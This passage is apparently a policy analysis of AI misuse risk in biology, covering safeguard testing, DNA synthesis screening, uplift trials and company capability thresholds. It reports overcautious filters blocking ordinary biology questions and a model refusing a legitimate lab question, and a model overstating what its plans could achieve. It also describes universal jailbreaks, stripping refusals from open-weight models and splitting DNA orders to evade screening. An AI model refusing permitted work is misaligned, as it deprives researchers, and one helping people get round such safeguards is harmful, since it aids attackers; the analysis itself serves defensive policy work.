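In the earlier formula for time horizons, a gap of *g* months makes the open model's horizon shorter than the closed model's by a factor of 2^(*g*/*d*), where *d* is the doubling time. With AISI's estimate of 4.7 months for *d*, the best open-weight model could complete tasks between about a third and just over half as long as the best closed model could. This puts an attacker who uses the open model at a disadvantage on the day of an attack. But if the gap stays the same, within months open models will be able to do anything closed models can do today, without a developer's supervision.

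A company can ban a user of its own service, improve its filters or withdraw a model. These measures don't stop people who have already downloaded a model's parameters, because their copies keep working and they can train them not to refuse requests. If someone discovers a dangerous ability a year after release, the developer cannot recall the model, though it can withhold the next one. The largest open-weight models still need expensive computers, and attackers who rent them may leave traces with the rental company.

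Some attackers already use open-weight models. In November 2025, Google described malware that Russian military hackers had used against Ukraine. The malware used a Qwen model to write its commands while it was running. One of the weapons researchers described in Anthropic's September report ran a model on a private network alongside Claude.

Copying may help keep the gap short. Anthropic accuses Alibaba, which makes Qwen, of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect over 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026, in part to train its own models. Anthropic's research suggests that a model trained on such exchanges can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even if few of the exchanges concern those subjects, and that Claude's safeguards do not carry over. Alibaba competes with Anthropic, and Anthropic has not published all its evidence, so these claims need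 independent confirmation.

### Why terrorists may adapt slowly

Hackers and fraudsters adapt quickly partly because they get a lot of practice. A scammer can send thousands of messages, see which ones bring in money and change the next batch the same day. Someone planning a biological attack may get only one attempt, so terrorists would probably be slower to learn how to use the same AI models.

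Few people have both the intent and the ability to carry out such an attack. David Manheim told Transformer that the first question to ask about terrorism is "why there is so little of it". According to the same article, the typical American mass shooter has no special expertise or resources, and might still choose a gun over a biological weapon even if he could use either. A gun is easier to get, and he can be much surer that it will work. Attackers who think this way would ignore a model's biological knowledge however good it became.

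Groups differ in how readily they adopt new methods. In *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz found that a group's organisation and its links with other groups helped to explain whether it took up suicide bombing. The Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, both experienced with bombs, never did. This suggests that a method can be inexpensive and well known and still not suit an established group. But suicide bombing required recruits who were willing to die and supporters who would accept it, whereas a group needs very little to try a chatbot.

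Terrorists may therefore use models first for what they already do. Kelley and colleagues note that several organisations have documented attempts to use generative AI for violent extremist and terrorist purposes, and the experts they convened worry about propaganda in particular. The group in Yemen, which Anthropic does not link to any named organisation, used Claude to improve rockets, a conventional weapon. When a test firing apparently failed, its members asked Claude within hours what had gone wrong.

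Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes only limited comfort from this. Transformer reports that he fears malicious but otherwise average people, of whom there may be many, will be able to use the intelligence of powerful AI. Past attackers chose their weapons when biological ones were very hard to make, so their choices are weaker evidence of what people would do if such weapons became easier to make. One widely reported success could also persuade others to copy it, as early suicide bombings in Lebanon did. Use of the method might then rise suddenly after years in which hardly anyone had tried it.

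## Can safeguards and outside controls offset rising capability?

More capable models and more practised attackers need not lead to more successful attacks. Developers can withhold dangerous help, and governments and suppliers can make the later steps of an attack harder or limit its damage. Misuse risk is roughly the number of attempts × the chance of success × the harm from each success, so a fall in one factor can cancel a rise in another.

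In the invented five-step project, the model's better planning advice raised a novice's chance of success from 0.45% to 1.46%. A control that cut the success rate at one physical step from 30% to about 9% would offset that gain, bringing the overall chance back to 0.45%.

Withholding help has a weakness that control over a physical step does not share. If a model multiplies an attacker's chance of success by *U*, and safeguards keep a share *b* of attackers from getting its help, the average chance rises by a factor of

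1 + (1 − *b*)(*U* − 1)

With *U* at 3.2 and safeguards that stop 80% of attackers, the factor is 1.44. If a later model has a *U* of 10, the factor rises to 2.8 with the same safeguards, and they would have to stop 95% of attackers to keep it at 1.44. Safeguards therefore have to improve as *U* rises to hold the risk steady. An outside control that blocks 70% of attempts to get a material blocks the same share however well they were planned, unless the model also helps people get round it.

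### Layers inside the product

Companies usually combine several safeguards. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, which costs little but works only if the model recognises the danger. They add classifiers that screen both questions and answers. They also monitor accounts, because a series of requests can reveal a purpose that no single request does, and they ban users who break the rules.

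Under vetted access, a company checks who a customer is and where they work, then relaxes the filters for that customer. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* that Anthropic disrupted five cases in which users' work could have supported biological weapons, and then concluded that companies would need "account and institutional signals" to establish that a user was legitimate. The text of a request is often not enough to show this, because a vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask the same question.

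### How well the safeguards hold

The best public evidence comes from AISI, whose experts pose as attackers and try to get forbidden answers. In every system they tested, they found a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests. The answers they obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

However, some systems have become much harder to defeat. In one test on biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness. On a system released six months later, the same job took over seven hours and required a new method. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

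That roughly fortyfold increase comes from comparing two systems on one of the most heavily defended subjects, so it does not describe the whole industry. Simple, widely available methods defeated the safeguards on some other recent systems, and AISI usually found safeguards much easier to defeat on subjects other than biological misuse. Safeguards also do not improve automatically as models become more capable. In data from a public competition, general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. AISI attributes the differences between systems mainly to how much effort companies put into safeguards.

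Seven hours of expert work would not deter a state, but it could stop many novices, particularly if the company monitors for attempts to bypass its safeguards. If every failed attempt carried a 5% chance of a ban, someone who needed 50 attempts would have about an 8% chance of completing them without being banned (0.95⁵⁰). The protection is weaker if banned users can open new accounts, or if one skilled person publishes a method that works for everyone until the company blocks it.

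AISI's longer times may not conflict with the trial by Zhang and colleagues, in which 89.6% of the participants with models showed no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. Those novices could choose among several models from mid-2025, and many of their questions concerned laboratory problems that a filter may rightly allow. If five models each independently refuse a request 80% of the time, the chance that at least one answers is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵), compared with 20% for a single model. An attacker can use the least protected model that is capable enough, so better safeguards at the best-defended company may do little to reduce the total risk.

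Adding more filters to one product can also help less than expected. Three layers that each stop 90% of dangerous requests would let through only 1 in 1,000 if they failed independently, but nearly 1 in 10 if the same harmless-looking wording got past all three. Refusals, classifiers and account reviews all depend largely on what the user types, so their failures are probably related. A company that makes DNA sees the order itself and can ask who the customer is, so it may catch someone whose prompts looked innocent.

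### What filters cost legitimate science

Stronger filters also block legitimate requests. The Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that blocked many ordinary biology questions. An update in August 2026 cut these false blocks by about 85%, and in September the company began giving vetted life scientists wider access.

Even an accurate filter will mostly block innocent people, because attackers are rare. If a million biology questions included ten from would-be attackers, a filter that caught nine of the ten but wrongly blocked 2% of the rest would stop about 20,000 legitimate questions. Reducing the false blocks by 85% would leave about 3,000, still more than 300 for each dangerous question caught.

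Some of those blocked questions may come from people working on vaccines, treatments or ways to detect outbreaks, so an overcautious filter can weaken other defences against the same threat. Anthropic says it wants to widen access because Fable 5 is useful to medical researchers.

Vetting reduces this problem, but it favours people with a recognised employer. Students, independent researchers and scientists in countries that a company does not serve may have access only to weaker models. Vetting also offers little protection against a trusted insider, such as the government scientist American investigators held responsible for the anthrax letters.

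### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Someone with a genetic sequence on a computer still needs physical DNA to use it. Many laboratories buy DNA from specialised companies, and some make it themselves with benchtop synthesizers, machines that print DNA to order. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces concern about this supply to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Private groups developed screening software in the mid-2000s, and companies could choose whether to use it.

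Gammack, in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, explains the checks from a DNA supplier's point of view. Software compares each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, the company investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order. The checks cost money and sometimes mean losing a sale, so a company that skips them can win business from one that does them.

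On 5 November 2026, the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, also called NSTM-6. (Nucleic acids are DNA and RNA.) The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its main requirements:

- Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers.
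- Certified suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA and RNA. They also have to check who is buying, report any order that the screening flags, and store their records for eight years or more.
- Benchtop machines must refuse any job that an approved screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the standards and test suppliers and screening systems with simulated attacks.

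Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from new funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The government will phase in the policy fully by October 2027.

The policy's largest gap is that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from suppliers that do not screen. This matters because a lone attacker is unlikely to have a federal grant. Suppliers may screen everyone rather than run two systems, but those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. A later administration could also revise the policy, and NIST may not get the funding its work depends on.

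*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal *Science*, quotes three biosecurity specialists who cautiously welcomed the policy. Drew Endy of Stanford University considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects it to make misuse harder, but worries that an attacker could split an order among suppliers so that no supplier sees all of it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the rules do not cover the many benchtop machines already in use, and that scientists can alter DNA without making it from scratch.

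Wide but incomplete screening would still let some dangerous orders through. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030, which are for more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers, and for 90% of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90% applied only to suppliers that screen, about 72% of all suppliers would catch a dangerous order. An attacker who chose suppliers at random would then have a 28% chance of getting an order past the first supplier, and a 63% chance of getting one past at least one of three.

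Those figures show why reporting matters as much as refusal. If the first supplier to flag an order alerts the police and they act at once, the attacker cannot try another supplier, and the chance of success stays close to 28%. Monrad and colleagues also want to keep attackers from learning which suppliers are lax, because an attacker who knew would not have to choose at random.

Artificial intelligence may make the screening less reliable. Gammack warns that a redesigned sequence could keep a dangerous function without closely resembling anything in the databases. Google DeepMind has demonstrated a partial solution, SynthID Bio, which watermarks AI-designed proteins. But watermarks can identify only designs from tools that add them, so screeners will still need methods that predict what an unfamiliar sequence does.

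Two bills in Congress could close the gap for private buyers, and they have unusual support. The signatories of an open letter published in June 2026 asked for mandatory screening and record-keeping. They included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Responsible suppliers have a commercial reason to want such a law, because competitors that now avoid these costs would have to pay them too.

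A national law would still leave out suppliers in other countries. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, compares American policy with efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. She suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty if foreign suppliers had to follow them to sell in the United States. That would give large exporters a strong incentive to comply, but would do little about suppliers with no American customers.

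### Materials, outbreaks and medicines

Controls on other biological materials are patchier. Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* explains that American border agents can seize a suspicious sample but have no standard procedure for identifying it. Some unlicensed American laboratories were found only by accident. Laws against possessing pathogens are less effective if inspectors cannot recognise the pathogens.

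A US policy issued in July 2026 also restricts federal funding for research that could make pathogens more dangerous. Jones Day (2026) notes that the policy itself calls for further legislation to reach research by all American organisations. It has the same weakness as the DNA rules, because the government's main power over laboratories comes from funding them.

If an attack succeeds anyway, early detection and treatment can reduce the harm. The benefit of speed is greatest for a contagious disease. If infections double every *d* days, detecting the outbreak *t* days sooner means that the number of infections when the response begins is smaller by a factor of

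2^(*t*/*d*)

If infections double every five days, a warning that comes 20 days earlier arrives when there are one-sixteenth as many. Officials still have to act on the warning, and early detection helps less against a toxin or a disease that does not spread between people. But it works the same way whether the attacker learned from a chatbot, a textbook or a professor, and it also helps against natural epidemics.

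Britain is investing in several of these defences. The UK government's *Biosecurity Frontiers Competition Slides* (2026) list genetic testing of hospital samples to identify unfamiliar infections, a "Biothreats Radar" that brings reports together, and a network of forensic laboratories that could help trace an attack to its source, which might also deter some attackers. Moderna opened an mRNA vaccine plant at Harwell in the year to July 2026, according to the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report* (2026). Manufacturers can redesign mRNA vaccines for a new pathogen faster than most older kinds, though testing and producing them still takes months.

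In October 2026, the UK government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit organisation that will use AI to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) says the lab will have up to £300 million in backing. Only £100 million of that is public money. The rest is credit for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). Credits may be very useful to researchers, but they cannot pay for laboratory staff, clinical trials or factories. The government has set aside a further £65 million for monitoring and medical countermeasures.

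The new lab has not produced results yet, and its first projects will not make chatbots safer. It could still lower the overall risk if better models sped up defensive work more than they helped attackers. Defenders have legal access to laboratories and the most capable models. But they have to test that a vaccine is safe and make millions of doses, so faster computer work will shorten only part of the process.

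### If text models became excellent advisers

Product safeguards would lose much of their value once people could get equally good advice from an open-weight model, whose safeguards they can remove. AISI reports early evidence that leaving certain harmful material out of the training data can keep a model from learning dangerous skills, but it's unclear how reliable or precise this method is.

Until then, safeguards on the leading models can provide time to adapt, which AISI calls an "adaptation buffer". That time may be short, because the best open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by about four months, while the American DNA policy alone will take 11 months to take full effect. If the same delays applied in future, a dangerous ability could become freely available before a control announced on the day the ability was discovered was fully in place. Governments would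 therefore need to prepare the outside controls before models gained such an ability.

DNA screening would still work if a model gave excellent advice, since advice cannot replace the physical material. But gaps in screening would matter more, because the model could help a novice find suppliers that do not screen or suggest another source. Screening that covers every supplier and recognises unfamiliar threats would hold up much better than today's partial system. The same applies to controls on pathogens and specialised equipment.

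Outbreak detection and medical countermeasures would be least affected, because they do not depend on keeping knowledge from anyone. They cannot protect the first victims, and a large enough attack could overwhelm them, so they are a poor substitute for stopping an attacker from getting the material.

Fraud and persuasion don't require a purchase comparable to a DNA order, since the model's text may be all the attacker needs. Outside controls therefore have to act on what the victim does next. For example, a bank can delay an unusual payment, or an employer can confirm a request by calling a known telephone number. These checks can work even if the message is perfect, but they can't stop it from changing a voter's mind.

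## How could anyone tell that the risk is rising?

Controls on DNA orders or pathogens take months or years to build, so governments need some warning before models start to give attackers much more help. Counting attacks won't provide that warning, because years can pass without one even after the risk has risen sharply. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project, and Transformer notes that no attack of the kind people fear has happened. But if the yearly chance of a catastrophic outbreak caused by people rose from 0.3%, the median estimate in the forecasting survey, to 3%, the chance of going three years without one would fall only from 99% to 91%.

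Researchers therefore have to use indirect signs:

| Indicator | What it measures | How early it warns | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | What a model can do alone | Often before release | Whether people can use the answers |
| Written uplift trials | How much better people plan and answer questions with a model | Within weeks of release, sometimes before it | Physical work |
| New models tested on old participants' questions | Whether newer models still give the bad advice that earlier users received | Within days of release | How people would act on better advice |
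| Wet-lab trials | Whether people complete physical work more often with a model | Months after release | Moderate effects, unless the trial is large; models released since |
| Safeguard tests | How hard it is to get forbidden help from one product | Before or soon after release | Help available from other models |
| Misuse reports | What attackers have tried | After the attempt | People whom nobody catches |
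| Forecasts | People's overall judgement of the risk | Whenever someone asks | Anything the forecasters don't know |

The quickest indicators are the furthest from an actual attack. Benchmarks also become less informative as models improve. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic still counts a score on the Virology Capabilities Test as notable if it reaches the expert average, which the leading models now far exceed. Small differences between scores above that average mean little. When Anthropic updated the software that runs the test, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 59% to 55% and Mythos 5's rose from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order.

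Giving new models the questions that novices asked in an earlier trial is an easy way to make tests more realistic. Like other real requests, these questions are often vague or missing details, flaws that benchmark writers usually remove. The comparison of 2025 and 2026 models by Rodriguez and colleagues suggests that this matters, because the older models did much worse with poor prompts. But a better first answer would have changed what the novice asked next, so the later questions in an old conversation soon stop being a fair test.

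Safeguard tests can mislead if they cover only one company. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes putting a legitimate question about preparing patient samples for genetic analysis to Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5 and four open-weight models. Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds and the others answered. A molecular biologist scored two of the open-weight answers at 85% and Opus 5's answer at 75%. One question is not enough to rank the models, but it shows how a company's refusals can become stricter without making the same information harder to get.

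Forecasts can account for steps that no experiment covers, but forecasters disagree widely. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the estimates of the chance of a catastrophic outbreak in 2028 ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Changes in the same people's estimates over time are probably more informative than the estimates themselves.

### A trial every six months

Of these, the wet-lab trial comes closest to the real question, but it is also the slowest. Luca Righetti, who helped run the Active Site trial, writes in an essay for METR that a company typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The trial ran for eight weeks, and four new frontier models came out during that time.

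Righetti does not think it feasible to run such a trial for every release. He proposes a separate series, perhaps two a year at first, each testing several models together. Companies would still use benchmarks for individual releases, and the trials would show how much benchmark scores mean for real work. If scores had risen ten points between two trials but novices did no better in the laboratory, a further ten-point rise would be less alarming. If novices had started to succeed, the same further rise would be a reason to act before the next trial.

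The plan accepts some risk between trials, so Righetti limits it to releases that a company can largely reverse, which excludes open-weight models. The delay also continues after the trial ends. Active Site ran its experiment in the summer of 2025 and published the results in February 2026. Open-weight models have recently caught up with closed ones in less time than that, so by the time the results of a trial on a closed model are published, people may be able to download an equally capable model.

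Skilled staff for these trials are harder to find than money. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, compared with Righetti's estimates of $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Two such trials a year would cost $3.8 million. But the first trial needed the dedicated attention of four people for over a year. Righetti expects later trials to be quicker and recommends building permanent teams that companies could fund jointly or government institutes could run.

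He also mentions a continuous trial, in which researchers keep recruiting participants as new models appear. That would shorten the wait, but it would need a control group throughout, because people who join in March may differ from those who join in October. If the aim were to compare models, each participant would also have to use only one, unlike participants in the Active Site trial.

### How many people a trial needs

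A trial can only raise an alarm if it has enough participants. Researchers usually look for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (the trial's power) while accepting a 5% chance of a false positive. The number of people needed in each group is then roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

where *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the success rates without and with a model, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. In the Active Site trial, 6.6% of the internet-only group completed all three core tasks. To detect a doubling, to 13.2%:

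*n* = 7.84 × (0.0616 + 0.1146) / 0.066² ≈ 317

The same formula gives the numbers for larger effects:

| Success rate with models | Risk ratio | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 13.2% | 2 | 317 |
| 19.8% | 3 | 99 |
| 21.6% | 3.3 | 81 |
| 33.0% | 5 | 32 |

Active Site had 77 people with models and 76 without. It could have caught a fivefold rise and would probably have missed a doubling. (The formula is rough when successes are this rare. A control group of 32 would contain about two, and an exact test would need somewhat more people.)

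The third row matches an example from Righetti, who suggests that a future trial might find an uplift of 15 percentage points and that the first trial's baseline would help people interpret it. A trial only slightly larger than the first could detect an uplift of that size. A repeat of the same size is therefore worth running, provided that nobody treats another null result as proof that the models do not help.

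Detecting a doubling would take 634 people. At the first trial's average of about $12,400 per participant, that would cost almost $8 million. Righetti says most of the costs are fixed, so the true cost should be lower. An easier task would not necessarily save money. Detecting the gap Active Site observed in cell culture, 69% against 55%, would take about 185 people per group.

Regular trials would partly solve this. Four trials the size of Active Site's would together have just over 300 people in each group, nearly enough to detect a doubling. But they would take two years at Righetti's pace, and the combined result would average over four generations of models. Repeating the trials also makes a false alarm more likely. If models had no effect, each trial would have a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit by luck, and there would be a 22% chance that at least one of ten trials did.

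### Company thresholds as alarms

Companies have to decide about each model long before such results exist. The largest ones have defined capability thresholds, which are dangerous abilities that call for stronger safeguards once a model has them.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling catastrophic risks, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and then use a known type of weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new type.

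OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 draws a similar line between High and Critical capability. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. It is Critical if it enables an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process with connected equipment and no human help. Because the 2021 baseline is fixed, a model that meets the High threshold still counts as High when competing models are equally helpful.

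These thresholds describe what people could do with a model, but few developers had tested that with people. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists a trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic. It lists none for OpenAI, whose GPT-4 trial was more than a year old by then. Anthropic's trial tested Claude Opus 4 with only eight to ten people in each group.

After that trial and other tests, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 gave roughly the kind of help it now calls CB-1, and it released the model in May 2025 with stricter safeguards. According to the Hindustan Times, OpenAI and Google also strengthened their precautions that year because they could no longer rule out such help for people with little scientific background. Anthropic's later decisions were:

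| Date | Model | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | No general release, mainly because of its hacking ability |
| May 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Not beyond the company's most capable model |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5 | Treated as CB-1. CB-2 not crossed, but a "much less clear" judgement than before |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | No more capable overall than Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5 |
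| September 2026 | Mythos 5.1 | Treated as CB-1. CB-2 not crossed, same extra restrictions as Mythos 5 |

Anthropic first applied the CB-1 designation because it could not show that a model was safe, which is sensible when a mistake could be catastrophic. It has kept applying the designation ever since. It still finds it difficult to say whether its newest models meet the threshold, and it treats them as if they do. The designation therefore cannot show whether a novice gets more help from Mythos 5.1 than from Opus 4.

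CB-2 could still give new information, but its wording changed shortly before the threshold became important. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the earlier version focused on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under the new version, a model meets the threshold only if it can stand in for world-leading specialists through the whole process. Anthropic calls this change a clarification. It appears in the system card for Opus 4.8, published on 28 May 2026.

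In June, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on new biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold under its new wording because it was weak at generating new ideas and recovering from serious errors. Anthropic would have found it much harder to argue that the model fell short under the old wording.

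Despite the change, Anthropic gave the public version, Fable 5, new filters for advanced biology and reserved the full biological abilities for vetted users. It also admitted that a determined and highly capable state might have a significant chance of getting the unprotected model, for example by stealing it, though it did not think such states were prioritizing this. It judged the overall risk of a catastrophe from new weapons to be low, but higher than for any earlier model. A yes-or-no threshold does not show that increase, and Anthropic's policy has moved away from such thresholds towards an overall assessment of risk (*Section 2*).

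### The decision on Mythos 5.1

The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 was close to CB-2 came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Three of the six teams had specialists in plant disease, but two of the other teams beat all three. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

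Every team had the model, so the only evidence for the time saved is the graders' estimate. There were also only six teams, so if specialist knowledge had made no difference, non-specialists would still have taken the top two places one time in five. When Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos 5.1 with five teams, the specialists came out slightly ahead, though graders could not reliably tell their plans from the non-specialists'. Together, the results suggest that the models close much of the gap between non-specialists and specialists on a written task, but they don't suggest that Mythos 5.1 is better or worse at this than Mythos 5.

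Anthropic relied mostly on experts who questioned Mythos 5.1 at length. Biologists gave it a median of 2 out of 4 for uplift, and those who had also tried Mythos 5 rated Mythos 5.1 the same or lower. Two chemists considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third scored it 0, meaning no better than a textbook or a simple web search. The model offered few new ideas, overstated what its plans could achieve and sometimes misrepresented published findings. Users who knew how to challenge it caught more of these errors.

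Outside reviewers who examined the published evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably does not cross CB-2. Their objections concerned the way Anthropic had reached the decision:

- It depended on the subjective ratings of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of them in chemistry.
- Anthropic had added no new automated test for CB-2 since May.
- In a test of designing RNA sequences, the model may have had too small a computing budget to show its full ability. The reviewers estimated that the human participants received two to ten times the resources.
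- Anthropic had given outside organisations a near-final version to assess other risks, but reported no independent assessment of the chemical and biological ones.

The last objection is the most serious. Anthropic decides what the threshold means, chooses the experts, interprets their ratings and earns money from the release. An independent body with access to the unpublished results could check the judgement without publishing anything dangerous. The reviewers say SecureBio has already done something similar for one of Anthropic's risk reports. The objection about the computing budget is less serious, because Mythos 5.1 already matched the top human participants and Anthropic based its decision on weaknesses elsewhere.

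Anthropic does not appear to have published a reply, but it had already conceded part of the argument in the system card. It says its confidence is modestly lower because most of the experts used an earlier version with its safeguards removed, which may have had worse judgement than the final model.

### What nobody has measured

The largest gap in the evidence is a controlled wet-lab trial with trained biologists. Experts have rated models and used them to plan and to answer questions, but nobody appears to have measured how much more laboratory work they complete with a model. The CB-2 threshold is about teams of this kind, and there are good reasons to expect trained people to get dangerous help before novices do.

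Righetti wants researchers to start piloting such studies now, and explains why they will be harder. Experts are difficult to recruit, success is harder to define in original research than in a standard procedure, and the work needs closer oversight because its results might be dangerous.

A trial could have each expert complete two harmless projects of similar difficulty, one with a model and one without, in random order. Comparing each expert's two times removes the differences in skill between people that make novice trials noisy. If the model shortened the work by an average of half the standard deviation of the differences between those two times, a trial of about 32 experts would have an 80% chance of detecting the effect (7.84 / 0.5²). It would still be hard to find two equally difficult projects where doing the first doesn't make the second easier.

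The later steps of an attack are also missing from the evidence. Olvera points out in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that the Active Site trial modelled a virus simpler than influenza and left out deployment. Sourcing materials, keeping an agent stable and testing it would be further obstacles. Nobody could responsibly run a realistic trial of a whole attack, so researchers will have to test these steps separately with harmless substitutes. Even the design work is partly unchecked, because Anthropic could not test in a laboratory whether Mythos 5's biological designs would function.

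### Readings that should change policy

When a new model sets a benchmark record, researchers should try it on the questions participants asked in earlier trials, which takes days. The record alone should not change policy. If the model no longer makes the mistakes that stopped those participants, researchers have a reason to start a new wet-lab trial. The 2026 models have already met this condition.

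If novices using current models did about 15 percentage points better than a control group in a trial, governments would have a reason to act. They could extend DNA screening to private buyers and ask developers to hold back open-weight models of similar ability. A single result might be a false alarm, so the first measures should be easy to undo, such as tighter filters or a delayed release, while another team repeats the trial. Developers need to have those filters ready beforehand, because recent ones probably took months to build, as Righetti notes.

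A large gain for trained biologists would call for a different response, because ordinary filters would block much of their legitimate work. Companies could offer the most useful abilities only to vetted laboratories, and governments could pay more attention to insiders and to who has access to pathogens.

A trial may come too late for open-weight models, because the best of them have probably passed the level of virology knowledge that worried companies in 2025. That is enough to justify screening every buyer's DNA orders now, since screening costs little compared with an epidemic and does not depend on which model an attacker uses.

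Policy should also allow restrictions to be loosened. If a trial with more than 300 people per group found that the latest models gave practised users no meaningful gain, companies would have good reason to loosen filters that obstruct ordinary biology. So far they have said much more about when they would add restrictions than about when they would remove them.
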